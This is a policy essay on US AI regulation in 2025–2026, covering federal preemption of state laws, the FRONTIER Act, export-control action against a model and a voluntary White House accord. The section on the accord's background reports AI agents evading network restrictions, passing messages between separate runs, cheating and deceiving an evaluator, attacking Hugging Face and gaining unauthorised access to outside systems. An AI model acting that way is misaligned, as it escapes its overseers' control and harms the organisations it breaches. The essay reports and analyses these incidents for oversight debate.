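Support for the shared transparency requirements now extends well beyond safety campaigners. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from a think tank that usually favours free markets, calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks and lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. These state laws and bills depend on Congress leaving the states free to act.

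## The United States federal attempt to override state AI laws

Since 2025, President Donald Trump and Republican leaders in Congress have tried to stop states from regulating AI. Their first proposal would have suspended state AI laws for ten years without replacing them. More recent bills would replace some state laws with federal duties, a few of which are stricter than anything in California's law. As of early December 2026, Congress has passed none of these proposals.

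In the United States, federal law overrides state law where the two conflict, and Congress can bar states from regulating a whole subject by statute. A federal agency can sometimes override state law if a statute gives it the power, but a president can't override state law by executive order. The administration has no such statute for AI, so it has relied mostly on pressure.

### The moratorium and the executive order

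In January 2025 Trump revoked President Joe Biden's executive order on AI, which had required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. This first step was deregulation in the strict sense, because it removed a federal rule.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, writes that the moratorium would have replaced all state AI laws that were not generally applicable with "essentially nothing". On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In November Republican leaders tried to add a similar ban to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes, according to Common Dreams' *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram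 Through AI Regulation Ban* (2025). Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that this attempt also failed.

On December 11, 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, printed in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It gave federal officials several tasks:

- The Justice Department had to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
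- The Commerce Department had to list "onerous" state laws. It also had to deny the states on the list part of their money from a federal broadband programme, as far as the law allowed.
- Other agencies had to consider making grants conditional on a state not passing such laws, or not enforcing them.
- The Federal Communications Commission had to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state ones.
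- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, had to explain when federal law on deception overrides state laws that make models alter "truthful outputs".
- Two of Trump's advisers had to draft a bill for Congress.

The draft bill had to preserve state laws on child safety, data centres and state governments' own use of AI. These exceptions do not bind the Justice Department's task force, which may challenge any state AI law that conflicts with the order's policy.

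Some of the order's legal theories look weak. One is that states unlawfully regulate business beyond their borders. The Supreme Court made that harder to argue in 2023, when it upheld a California ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though most of the pigs lived in other states. The deception theory is narrow. Trump's example was a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination", which he claimed might force models to produce false results. The theory barely applies to California's transparency law, which makes developers publish documents and doesn't change what a model tells its users.

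On March 20, 2026, the White House sent Congress a legislative framework, a set of recommendations with no legal force. According to Morgan Lewis' *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center* (2026), under the framework Congress would override state AI laws that it found unduly burdensome, and would leave oversight to existing agencies and industry-led standards instead of creating an AI regulator. States would keep some generally applicable laws and control over their own use of AI.

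The FTC published its deception theory for comment on July 1. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes the proposed statement, under which a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. By then Colorado had replaced its law with a milder one, before any court ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and xAI. This shows that a state can give way without a court ruling that it must, although the lawsuits may not have been decisive, since the law was controversial before anyone sued.

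### Utah's HB 286

The administration put pressure on Republican states too. In 2026 Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah who used to manage technology sales at Google, proposed a frontier AI bill called HB 286. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the bill used the same computing and revenue thresholds as California's law. It would have required the largest developers to publish a safety plan and report incidents to a state office within 15 days. They would also have needed a child protection plan if their chatbots had a million monthly users and were likely to be used by minors. Whistleblowers could have sued over retaliation.

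On February 12 the White House wrote to the majority leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286 and considered it "unfixable". A House committee had backed the bill unanimously, but it died in the Senate. Its duties were about as light as California's, so "unfixable" suggests that the White House objected to a state writing such rules at all. The bill's child protection plan made no difference, although Trump's order had told his advisers to exempt state child safety laws from their own bill.

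In June, Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in a Republican primary with 69.5 per cent of the vote. He plans to bring the bill back in the next session.

### Mythos and the change of tone

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented cyber capabilities. Bullock writes that until then the administration had dismissed concerns about national security risks from AI and had engaged with the subject mainly by trying to override state safety laws. After the announcement, senior officials began to talk about balancing innovation with safety. Some considered requiring developers to get a licence before releasing a frontier model, much as drug makers need approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

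The likely reason is that Mythos made the danger concrete in a form governments already understood. An official who thought runaway AI was science fiction could still see the problem with a model that can break into computer networks. The federal government also has agencies responsible for defending against such attacks.

In early June, Trump signed an order setting up voluntary reviews, led by the National Security Agency, of new models' hacking abilities. On June 12, the government went much further and used export-control law to forbid Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5, a model in the same class as Mythos. According to Bullock, this meant in practice withdrawing the model from the public.

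The Fable order was harsher than anything in California's law, though the administration that issued it had spent eighteen months criticizing regulation. Bullock takes no position on whether the order was justified. He objects that officials had to improvise with powers meant for other purposes and gave Anthropic no due process, and he thinks Congress should write a proper procedure. Developers have reason to want one too, because they can plan around a published rule with a right of appeal but not around a sudden order.

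Another incident in July added to the pressure. When Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, co-sponsored a federal safety bill, she said in a release from Rep. Trahan's office that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. She was evidently referring to OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face.

### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

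On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Bullock reports that Mythos helped persuade Trahan to support it. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office, large frontier developers would publish and follow safety frameworks, report serious incidents, and submit to audits by private organisations licensed by the Commerce Department. In return, states would lose the power for three years to regulate the development of AI models, though they could still regulate how people use AI.

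Laws on AI development are hard to separate from laws on AI use. The draft would have displaced state laws "specifically regulating" development, and Bullock expects courts to look at what a law does in practice. The Supreme Court once struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because it worked as an order to slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could regulate. A state rule about what chatbots may tell children might be struck down for the same reason if developers could comply only by changing how they train the model. Bullock thinks the draft would almost certainly have overridden parts of a Texas law against AI systems built to produce child sexual abuse material. He calls the draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but thinks its preemption clause would have made it harmful overall.

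The draft drew opposition from people who seldom agree. Labour unions and consumer groups rejected it, and 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze. The Texas conservative Chip Roy called federal preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Public opinion also made it hard to win support for a freeze. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites a survey in which 65 per cent of Americans, including 53 per cent of Republicans, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

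Obernolte and Trahan then split the draft into separate bills. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven of them cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The safety provisions went into the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on July 23.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and sets three tiers of duties. Every frontier developer would publish a transparency report with each new model and report critical incidents. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit of whether they follow it. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending would have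 to give ongoing access to a licensed outside organisation, which would judge whether their safeguards are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk.

This is stricter than California's SB 53 in several ways. California requires no outside audit and caps fines at $1 million per violation, while the federal fine could reach $1 million a day. The federal definition of a critical incident includes any loss of control over a model, even if nobody gets hurt, so it would probably have covered the Hugging Face attack. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewals. No other federal official could restrict a model on those grounds, which would make it harder to repeat the improvised order against Fable 5.

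The bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office lists the existing California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of what the clause targets, although the word "new" might seem to exempt them.

The clause is much narrower than the June draft, but it still has two gaps. First, it would take effect on enactment, while developers would have a year to publish their frameworks, so state duties could lapse well before federal ones began. In a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases, the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute otherwise praised the bill but asked Congress to fix this gap. Second, the clause protects every company that builds an AI model, but the federal duties apply only above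 the compute threshold, which the Commerce Department could raise but not lower. If a model below the threshold became dangerous, no state could require its developer to disclose the risk, and the FRONTIER Act would not require it either.

| Proposal | State laws it would override | Federal duties in exchange | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium (2025) | nearly all laws specific to AI | none | ten years |
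| Great American AI Act draft (June 2026) | laws on how developers build models | frameworks, incident reports, audits | three years |
| FRONTIER Act as introduced (July 2026) | developers' duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports | similar, plus emergency orders | no end date |
| Trahan's revision (November 2026) | only those less protective than the federal law | wider incident reports, and audits of AI that helps to build new AI | full text unpublished |

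### Ceilings and floors

Trahan's revision changes the kind of preemption. Suppose a federal law gives developers 15 days to report a serious incident, and a state gives them two. If the federal law is a ceiling, the state's rule is void and developers have 15 days everywhere. If the federal law is a floor, the two-day rule survives in that state, and only a weaker rule, such as one allowing 30 days, is preempted.

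A floor can be hard to apply. If the two-day rule applied only to incidents in which someone died, it would set a shorter deadline than the federal rule but cover fewer cases. A court or an agency would then have to decide whether it was "more protective", and developers might wait years for a decision.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act sets a ceiling on state law in its three areas. On November 19, Trahan released a summary of a new version with what she calls "floor preemption". *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte has not signed on to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him. Her bargaining position is stronger than it was in the summer because Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate.

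Those majorities take office in January, when any bill that has not passed must start again. They make a pure moratorium very unlikely but are too small to guarantee a floor, because ending a Senate filibuster takes 60 votes and Trump can veto whatever passes. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports on a December 1 debate between Fiefia, EPIC's director Alan Butler, and Matt Schruers, who leads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group. None of them confidently predicted a comprehensive law within a year.

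### A binding law that may mean fewer rules

Preemption is hard to classify as regulation or deregulation. A preemption statute is binding law, but it binds state legislatures. The 2025 moratorium would have been a binding federal law whose only effect was to remove duties. The FRONTIER Act would give the largest developers more duties than they have now and might leave some smaller ones with fewer.

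Politicians have taken advantage of this in naming their proposals. Trump's order is titled *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), but its address on the White House website contains the words "eliminating state law obstruction". The Great American AI Act places its preemption clause in a title called "Frontier Artificial Intelligence Governance", under the heading "Federalization of State Laws". "Federalization" suggests that the federal government will take over a state's rules and keep enforcing them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) points out that the draft does not distinguish between federalising a law and preempting it.

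Opponents use the same vocabulary. In November 2025 the consumer group Public Citizen argued that lawmakers "serious about AI governance" would create enforceable national protections as a floor. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation complained that the June draft would turn the states' floor into "a federal ceiling".

Counting the duties in a bill is a better guide than its title to whether it regulates or deregulates, but even the count can mislead. A preemption clause makes state laws unenforceable as soon as it takes effect, while the federal duties need regulations, licensed auditors and officials who want to enforce them. Both House bills give that work to the Commerce Department, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, has generally signalled scepticism about AI safety concerns. The FRONTIER Act partly guards against weak federal enforcement by letting state attorneys general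 enforce the federal rules. But if the department did little, a bill with strict duties could still deregulate in practice.

### The patchwork of state laws

The most common argument for preemption is that companies can't reasonably follow 50 sets of rules. Trump makes this argument in his order, and some Democrats make it too. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Obernolte's office, the California Democrat Scott Peters praises the bill for offering uniform standards instead of a fifty-state patchwork.

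CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, so the number of bills mostly measures legislators' interest in AI. The 131 laws are a real burden for a company affected by all of them, but few companies are, because the laws deal with matters as different as deepfakes, workplace surveillance and data privacy. A frontier developer faces three state frontier laws, which have the same compute threshold and very similar duties. If it meets the shortest deadline and the broadest requirement among them, it will usually comply with all three.

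CCIA also estimated in November 2025 that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this, or 94 per cent, is extra tax revenue that the group's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, expects from faster adoption of AI, and very little is compliance cost. The estimate therefore assumes that state laws slow adoption, that preemption would speed it up again, that adoption raises productivity by a certain amount, and that the gains show up in taxable income. The figures for adoption and productivity are CCIA's own. If preemption sped up adoption by only half as much as CCIA assumes, and revenue fell in proportion, the saving would drop to about $320 billion. If preemption had no effect on adoption, the saving would be about $39 billion.

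Even the first link is doubtful for frontier laws, because SB 53 doesn't require a hospital or a bank to do anything before it adopts a model. The estimate also covers only the federal budget, so it leaves out any benefit to the public from harm that state laws prevent.

Schruers made a better argument at the December debate, where he gave examples of conflicting rules. Some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they could use to do it. States may also define an AI product differently, and small firms may withdraw from a state because they can't afford to find out whether its law covers them. These are good reasons for harmonising rules on AI products, but weaker reasons for overriding frontier laws, whose main duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

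The best case for a federal law on frontier AI is that states lack the capacity to enforce their own. Bullock gives the example of xAI, which complies with California's law by publishing a bare-bones framework, and California has no realistic way to demand more. Illinois requires audits but gives no agency explicit power to write detailed rules for auditors, whom the developers choose and pay. Bullock fears that auditors will compete to be the least troublesome to developers. A federal department could set standards for auditors and revoke their licences. But it could do so under a federal law that set only minimum requirements, so this argument doesn't support a ban on stricter state laws.

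The drawback of a floor is that states could still add different rules on top of it. How much that matters depends on how good the federal rules are. Butler argued that Congress should match the strongest state protections. On this view, a law that strong could provide a common standard, and the ordinary rule that federal law prevails in a direct conflict could deal with the remaining disagreements.

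### The internet precedent

Supporters of a light national standard often point to the early internet. On July 1, 1997, President Bill Clinton's administration published *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, a policy paper led by his adviser Ira Magaziner. Its principles were that the private sector should lead and that governments should avoid undue restrictions on online trade. Where governments had to act, they should aim for a "predictable, minimalist, consistent and simple legal environment". The administration preferred self-regulation even on privacy, but warned that it would reconsider if industry failed to protect people. The "minimally burdensome national standard" in Trump's order closely resembles this approach in wording and spirit.

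Admirers credit the 1997 framework with the success of American internet companies. Adam Thierer, a critic of California's AI bills, argued in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) that entrepreneurs flourished because they didn't need officials' approval before trying something new. He is probably partly right, because if a start-up had needed a licence to open an online marketplace in 1997, it might never have opened one.

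It is unclear how much of this success came from light rules. American companies also had deep capital markets and a very large home market. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who attributes Europe's lag in technology mainly to fragmented capital markets, punitive bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and inflexible labour markets. And one of the most important legal protections for internet companies was a binding statute, Section 230, which was enacted in 1996 and shields websites from liability for most of what their users post.

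Critics blame the 1997 approach for weak privacy protection, and the early evidence supports them. In 2000 the FTC surveyed a random sample of busy commercial websites and found that only 20 per cent at least partly followed all four of its basic privacy principles. A majority of the commissioners concluded that self-regulation was not enough and asked Congress for a privacy law. Congress didn't pass one, and in 2018 California passed its own. Blaming a paper from 1997 for the harms of social media is less fair, since later governments had two decades to change course.

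The 1997 framework is a weak precedent for overriding the states, because it was a policy paper and cancelled no state laws. In 2002 California passed the first law requiring companies to tell people about data breaches, and every other state eventually followed. Congress did override states on particular points, including internet taxes and junk email. In 1998 it imposed a three-year moratorium on new state taxes on internet access, which it repeatedly renewed and made permanent in 2016. In 2003 it passed a law that let companies send commercial email until the recipient opted out. This displaced a stricter California law, which would have required consent first, days before the California law took effect. These cases suggest that a three-year freeze on state AI laws, or a federal limit on how strict they can be, could also last.

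The internet analogy also depends on early mistakes being small enough to learn from, which was mostly true of online shops but is less obviously true of models that can attack computer networks.

### The race with China

In his order, Trump also argues for overriding the states on the grounds that the United States is in a race with its adversaries, and "to win, United States AI companies must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". Companies have made the same case. In 2025 OpenAI told the government that state rules could undermine national security, and Google asked for federal preemption of state laws on frontier models.

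Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, accepts that AI raises national security problems but thinks deregulation makes them worse. Abiri calls the opposing view the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it holds only if a temporary speedup produces a lasting lead, safety rules slow developers enough to matter, and the security gained by being first exceeds the new dangers of developing AI quickly with few rules.

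Abiri's main evidence that a lead would not last is how fast Chinese developers caught up. On Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes on models' answers, the best American model led the best Chinese one by 9.3 per cent in January 2024 and by 1.7 per cent in February 2025. The gap narrowed even though American companies attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, compared with $9.3 billion in China. Abiri attributes this to falling computing costs, the open release of many models, and researchers taking their knowledge with them when they change jobs.

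These figures are nearly two years old, and a ranking of public models doesn't cover those that companies haven't released. A short lead might also matter a great deal, because if AI systems can speed up AI research, a developer a few months ahead could use them to extend its lead. Abiri argues in reply that early rules on nuclear weapons, chemical weapons and biotechnology gave lasting advantages to the countries that followed them. But this doesn't answer the objection, because none of those technologies could improve itself.

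Abiri's evidence that rules impose little burden is mostly borrowed from other industries, and some of it makes the wrong comparison. British financial start-ups in a "regulatory sandbox", where they test products under supervision, got authorisation 40 per cent faster than under the standard procedure. The FDA's median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the process. Both cases show that good regulation is faster than bad regulation, but neither compares regulation with no regulation. Abiri also cites a review of environmental rules which found that their effects on competitiveness were generally small. That is good evidence that rules don't cripple an industry, but not that they speed it up.

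China's binding rules for generative AI reportedly delayed the release of Baidu's chatbot by about six months. Abiri reasonably cites this to show that Chinese companies are regulated too. But the example also supports the opposing argument, because if leads in AI last only months, a six-month delay could erase one.

The race argument is therefore strongest against rules that delay a release, such as licensing. The state laws now in force require developers to publish documents and report incidents, which doesn't delay releases, and it is hard to see how it could make the United States lose its lead. The argument also depends much more on how strict the rules are than on which government writes them, since a demanding federal licence would slow American developers far more than three mild state laws.

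Abiri questions whether being first makes a country safer, because fast, careless development also arms its rivals, who can steal or copy what it builds. In the near term the danger is disinformation and cyberattacks, later it is biological weapons, and eventually it is AI that nobody can control. The title *Mutually Assured Deregulation* means that each country's haste gives the others a reason to hurry too. American restraint would reduce the risk from American models, which American law can most easily reach, although supporters of racing can correctly answer that it would not stop a Chinese laboratory from building something dangerous. The administration acted on similar reasoning in June 2026, when it restricted Fable 5 because it thought access to an American model was a threat to national security.

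## The White House accord of September 2026 and company self-regulation

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies endorsed internal controls, outside audits and board oversight for their frontier models, and Trump praised them for policing themselves. The accord is voluntary, with no law to enforce it. Companies made similar promises in 2023 and 2024, and researchers have since checked how well they kept them.

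### What led to the accord

The attack on Hugging Face in July followed two months of warning signs inside OpenAI. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts the findings of a United Nations scientific panel. Between May and July, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) got around network restrictions during training and testing. They passed messages between runs that should have been separate, and they cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. OpenAI wiped the agents' message board, but the agents built another within days of the tests restarting. Engineers had seen some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July.

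Other developers then disclosed their own incidents. Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts and eventually found four cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Google and Meta also reported incidents, according to Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026).

In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the industry had to slow the pace at which it improves its most capable models. Amodei promised outside evaluators permanent access at the level of an employee, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Both also pushed for government guardrails, as NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reports. Trump ruled out federal regulation of AI, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*

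The administration already had a voluntary scheme for reviewing new models, which Trump had ordered in June. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, Nolan (2026) reports that officials met the largest companies in August and kept the rules private, which annoyed smaller developers. In the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation and other advocates asked Trump to publish the rules. Trump did publish the accord, posting it on Truth Social the day he signed it.

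### The text

Five chief executives signed: Amodei for Anthropic, Elon Musk for xAI, Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia, Sundar Pichai for Google and Mark Zuckerberg for Meta. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed in place of Altman. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Both companies train their own large models.

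The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of the accord's text. The core of the accord is a list of "four layers of controls and audits".

| Layer | What the companies endorsed | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | monitoring what models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially on cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keeping them from hacking other systems | how good the controls must be, and what happens to a model that gets past them |
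| Internal team | staff who check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | whether the team can stop a training run or a release |
| Outside audit | an independent auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work as intended | who picks the auditor, which standards apply and whether anyone publishes the results |
| Board committee | independent directors who receive reports from the other layers and see that problems get fixed | what counts as independent, and what the directors must tell the public |

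This is governance in the corporate sense. Banks have a similar arrangement, in which managers control risks, internal auditors check the managers, outside auditors check the accounts and a board committee hears from all of them. But banks also have public supervisors who can examine and punish them, while the accord provides no oversight above the board. Jay Clayton, who leads Trump's AI task force, has pointed to finance as a model, where the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission worked out risk models with the industry, but those agencies already had legal powers when they did so.

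The audit is also narrower than it sounds, because checking whether controls work "as intended" means checking them against the company's intention. If a developer decides that a control should block nine out of ten attempts to leave a test environment, the auditor can confirm that it works as intended even though one attempt in ten succeeds.

The accord is weakly worded. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, Connor Martin judges it by the legal standard for agreements that companies must sign with the committee that reviews foreign investment, which Martin helped to run at the US Treasury. The law requires the terms of those agreements to be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. In the accord, the companies only "believe each company should" adopt the four layers. Martin thinks any government lawyer would strike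 "believe" and "should", because nobody could ever prove such a statement false. The accord uses "will" only where the companies promise to meet regularly to set standards and best practices.

The companies use one firmer phrase near the end, where they write that whether or not the law requires the controls and audits, "each of our companies are committed to doing this". A signatory that never hired an auditor would struggle to reconcile that with its statement.

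Lawyers have reasons to prefer soft wording. Mondaq's *2026 Annual Report And Proxy Season* suggests that companies may be wise to describe their plans in climate disclosures as aspirations instead of commitments to specific results, because misleading statements can bring enforcement and fines. The accord's soft wording protects its signatories in the same way, though there is no evidence that its drafters had this in mind.

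The accord contains no penalties and doesn't require anyone to publish an audit. It also doesn't define "frontier model", so each signatory can decide for itself which models qualify. California's law and the FRONTIER Act both use a compute threshold to define the term.

### The December dates and the task force

On October 4 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy. Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence and a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, leads it with three other officials, including FTC chair Andrew Ferguson. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) states that the group has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. When Trump announced it, the group had no assigned role in enforcing the accord.

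The six companies agreed on deadlines for the accord with the task force on December 3, according to Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By December 31, each company will form its internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls. The promise about the board is softer, since the companies only "will aim to" have a board committee meet by the end of January to review compliance, according to the White House statement in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

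This is an improvement on the September accord, because a journalist can find out in January whether Meta has an auditor. Oddly, though, the auditors are due a month before the standards they would presumably audit against. That could be useful if the auditors help write the standards, but the White House calls the standards "internal", and nothing published so far obliges the six companies to adopt the same ones. The auditors also have no deadline for finishing, as Stan points out, and the commitments remain voluntary.

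### "Morally binding"

When a reporter asked whether the accord was binding, Trump replied, "I think it's morally binding." He also compared it to a constitution. Someone who breaks a purely moral obligation can be blamed but not taken to court. The comparison is therefore poor, since American courts regularly enforce the Constitution. The Republican Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, more accurately called the accord a statement of principles and voluntary commitments.

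The companies made their promises to a president, whose administration can put pressure on them in ways the public cannot. In June it had used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, the company had as little as ninety minutes to comply, and an anonymous official called the order a last resort "after begging them for hours to work with us". The Commerce Department lifted the order nineteen days later, after Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious use. As with the accord, no AI statute required any of this. A company that openly ignored the accord could reasonably worry about similar treatment, but officials could as easily put such pressure on a company that had annoyed them as on one that had skipped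 an audit.

The likeliest legal route is the law on deception. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices. Under the FTC's usual test, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decisions. How a case over the accord would go depends on what the company did:

- Suppose a developer tells customers that an independent auditor has approved its controls, and no auditor has. That is a false statement about a present fact, and the FTC would have a fairly simple case.
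- Suppose instead that a developer signed the accord and never hired anyone. The FTC would have to show that customers took the accord as a promise and cared about it, or that the company never meant to keep it. "Believe" and "should" would help the company. "Committed to doing this" would help the FTC, and so would the passage in which the signatories say the four layers will give customers confidence.
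- Suppose the developer hires a lenient auditor, sets itself low standards and meets them. It has told nobody anything false, so there is no deception to punish.

The FTC has enforced voluntary promises before, mostly on privacy. It brought cases against companies that falsely claimed to follow the "Safe Harbor", a voluntary scheme for handling Europeans' personal data. In 2011 Facebook, now Meta, settled charges that it had broken its privacy promises to users. It paid no fine then, but in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the settlement. Section 5 cases usually follow this pattern, with a first offence leading to an order and large fines coming only if the company breaks the order.

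The Obama administration wanted to make this kind of enforcement routine. Brookings' *Rulemaking and its discontents* describes the administration's 2012 plan, under which companies, experts and civil society would have written privacy codes together and the FTC would have enforced them. The administration argued that codes could be quicker and more flexible than ordinary rulemaking. This would have been co-regulation, but Congress never passed the necessary law. The 2026 accord also leaves the standards to industry, but it doesn't provide for their enforcement.

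The FTC would also have to be willing to sue. Its chairman helps lead the task force, and he would be taking action over an agreement the president had celebrated. State attorneys general are freer to act. California's lawsuit against OpenAI already alleges that the company misled the public about the safety of its testing.

### The case for letting companies police themselves

Companies know their own systems best and can change their practices fastest. A developer can change how it isolates its tests in an afternoon, for example. R Street Institute (2023), a free-market think tank, argued that keeping AI in line with human values takes a lot of trial and error, which is hard to do under uniform rules from above. Events in the summer of 2026 partly support this argument. A legislator writing in 2025 would hardly have thought to regulate message boards that agents build for one another, and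 California's law didn't cover the Hugging Face attack.

However, a company can know the most about its own systems and still miss a problem. OpenAI had the traffic records in May, but nobody there understood them until two months later. An outside auditor might have missed the problem too, but looking for such problems would have been its only job.

Companies also fear for their reputations. A hospital or a bank won't buy a model that might break into somebody else's network. Zuckerberg defended the accord by writing that its audits and reviews should give people more confidence in the technology, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Anthropic's search of its own transcripts after OpenAI's disclosure is some evidence that the industry cares about trust, since the results were embarrassing and outsiders would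 otherwise have had difficulty finding them.

Voluntary standards can also become law. Coglianese (2022) notes that codes from private standards bodies shape industries even while voluntary, and that governments can later make them binding by referring to them in legislation. The accord's signatories wrote that it "may make sense" to codify their four layers over time. A legislature that waited a year would know which kinds of audit had worked.

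Rosenbacke and colleagues make a related argument from history. They looked at fifty older ways of keeping people in check, from football referees to the cord that lets any worker on a Toyota line stop the factory, and found that almost all began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the others. Banking supervision started as an agreement among banks and later became law. This is encouraging for those who see the accord as a first step, but the list includes only mechanisms that survived. We can't tell from it how many voluntary efforts failed, and there may have been far more of those.

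### The case against

The main problem is competition. Martin distinguishes whether the companies should slow down to work on safety from whether they will, two questions that people tend to confuse. Money, staff and computing power that go into safety can't go into a better product, so a company has a business reason to move them only if extra safety work brings in at least as much money as a more capable model would. Anthropic had an operating loss of $8 billion in 2025 on revenue of $4.6 billion. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that it has also signed computing deals worth up to $517 billion. A company in that position can be sincere about safety and still find it very hard to delay a release while its rivals go ahead.

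Fear for reputation also deters developers only if people are likely to find out. Suppose that skipping a month of tests would earn a developer $500 million, and that exposure would cost it $2 billion in lost business. Skipping the tests pays on average if the chance of exposure is below 25 per cent. Under the accord the auditor reports to the board and nobody has to publish anything, which keeps that chance low. Requiring a published summary of each audit would strengthen the reputational incentive more than additional signatures would.

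Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, including agreements by AI companies to slow down together in response to competitive pressure. Amodei asked the government to waive those restrictions for work on safety. Martin thinks Trump's signature might signal that federal officials won't enforce antitrust law against the companies when they meet to set standards. Private plaintiffs could still sue, and Crowell & Moring report that some already have, over alleged coordination to slow AI development. Companies may therefore need Congress's permission to regulate themselves collectively.

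Critics also object that the companies set their own standards. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, complains in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026) that the accord lets them define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Developers also largely set their own standards in safety frameworks under California's law, but they must publish those standards and can face a fine for ignoring them.

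Finally, the accord provides no remedy for victims. If a signatory neglected its controls and another company suffered an attack like the one on Hugging Face as a result, the victim would have to rely on general law. Some companies do regulate themselves well, so Senator Elizabeth Warren went too far in calling self-regulation "a recipe for disaster", but the accord gives the public no recourse against those that regulate themselves badly.

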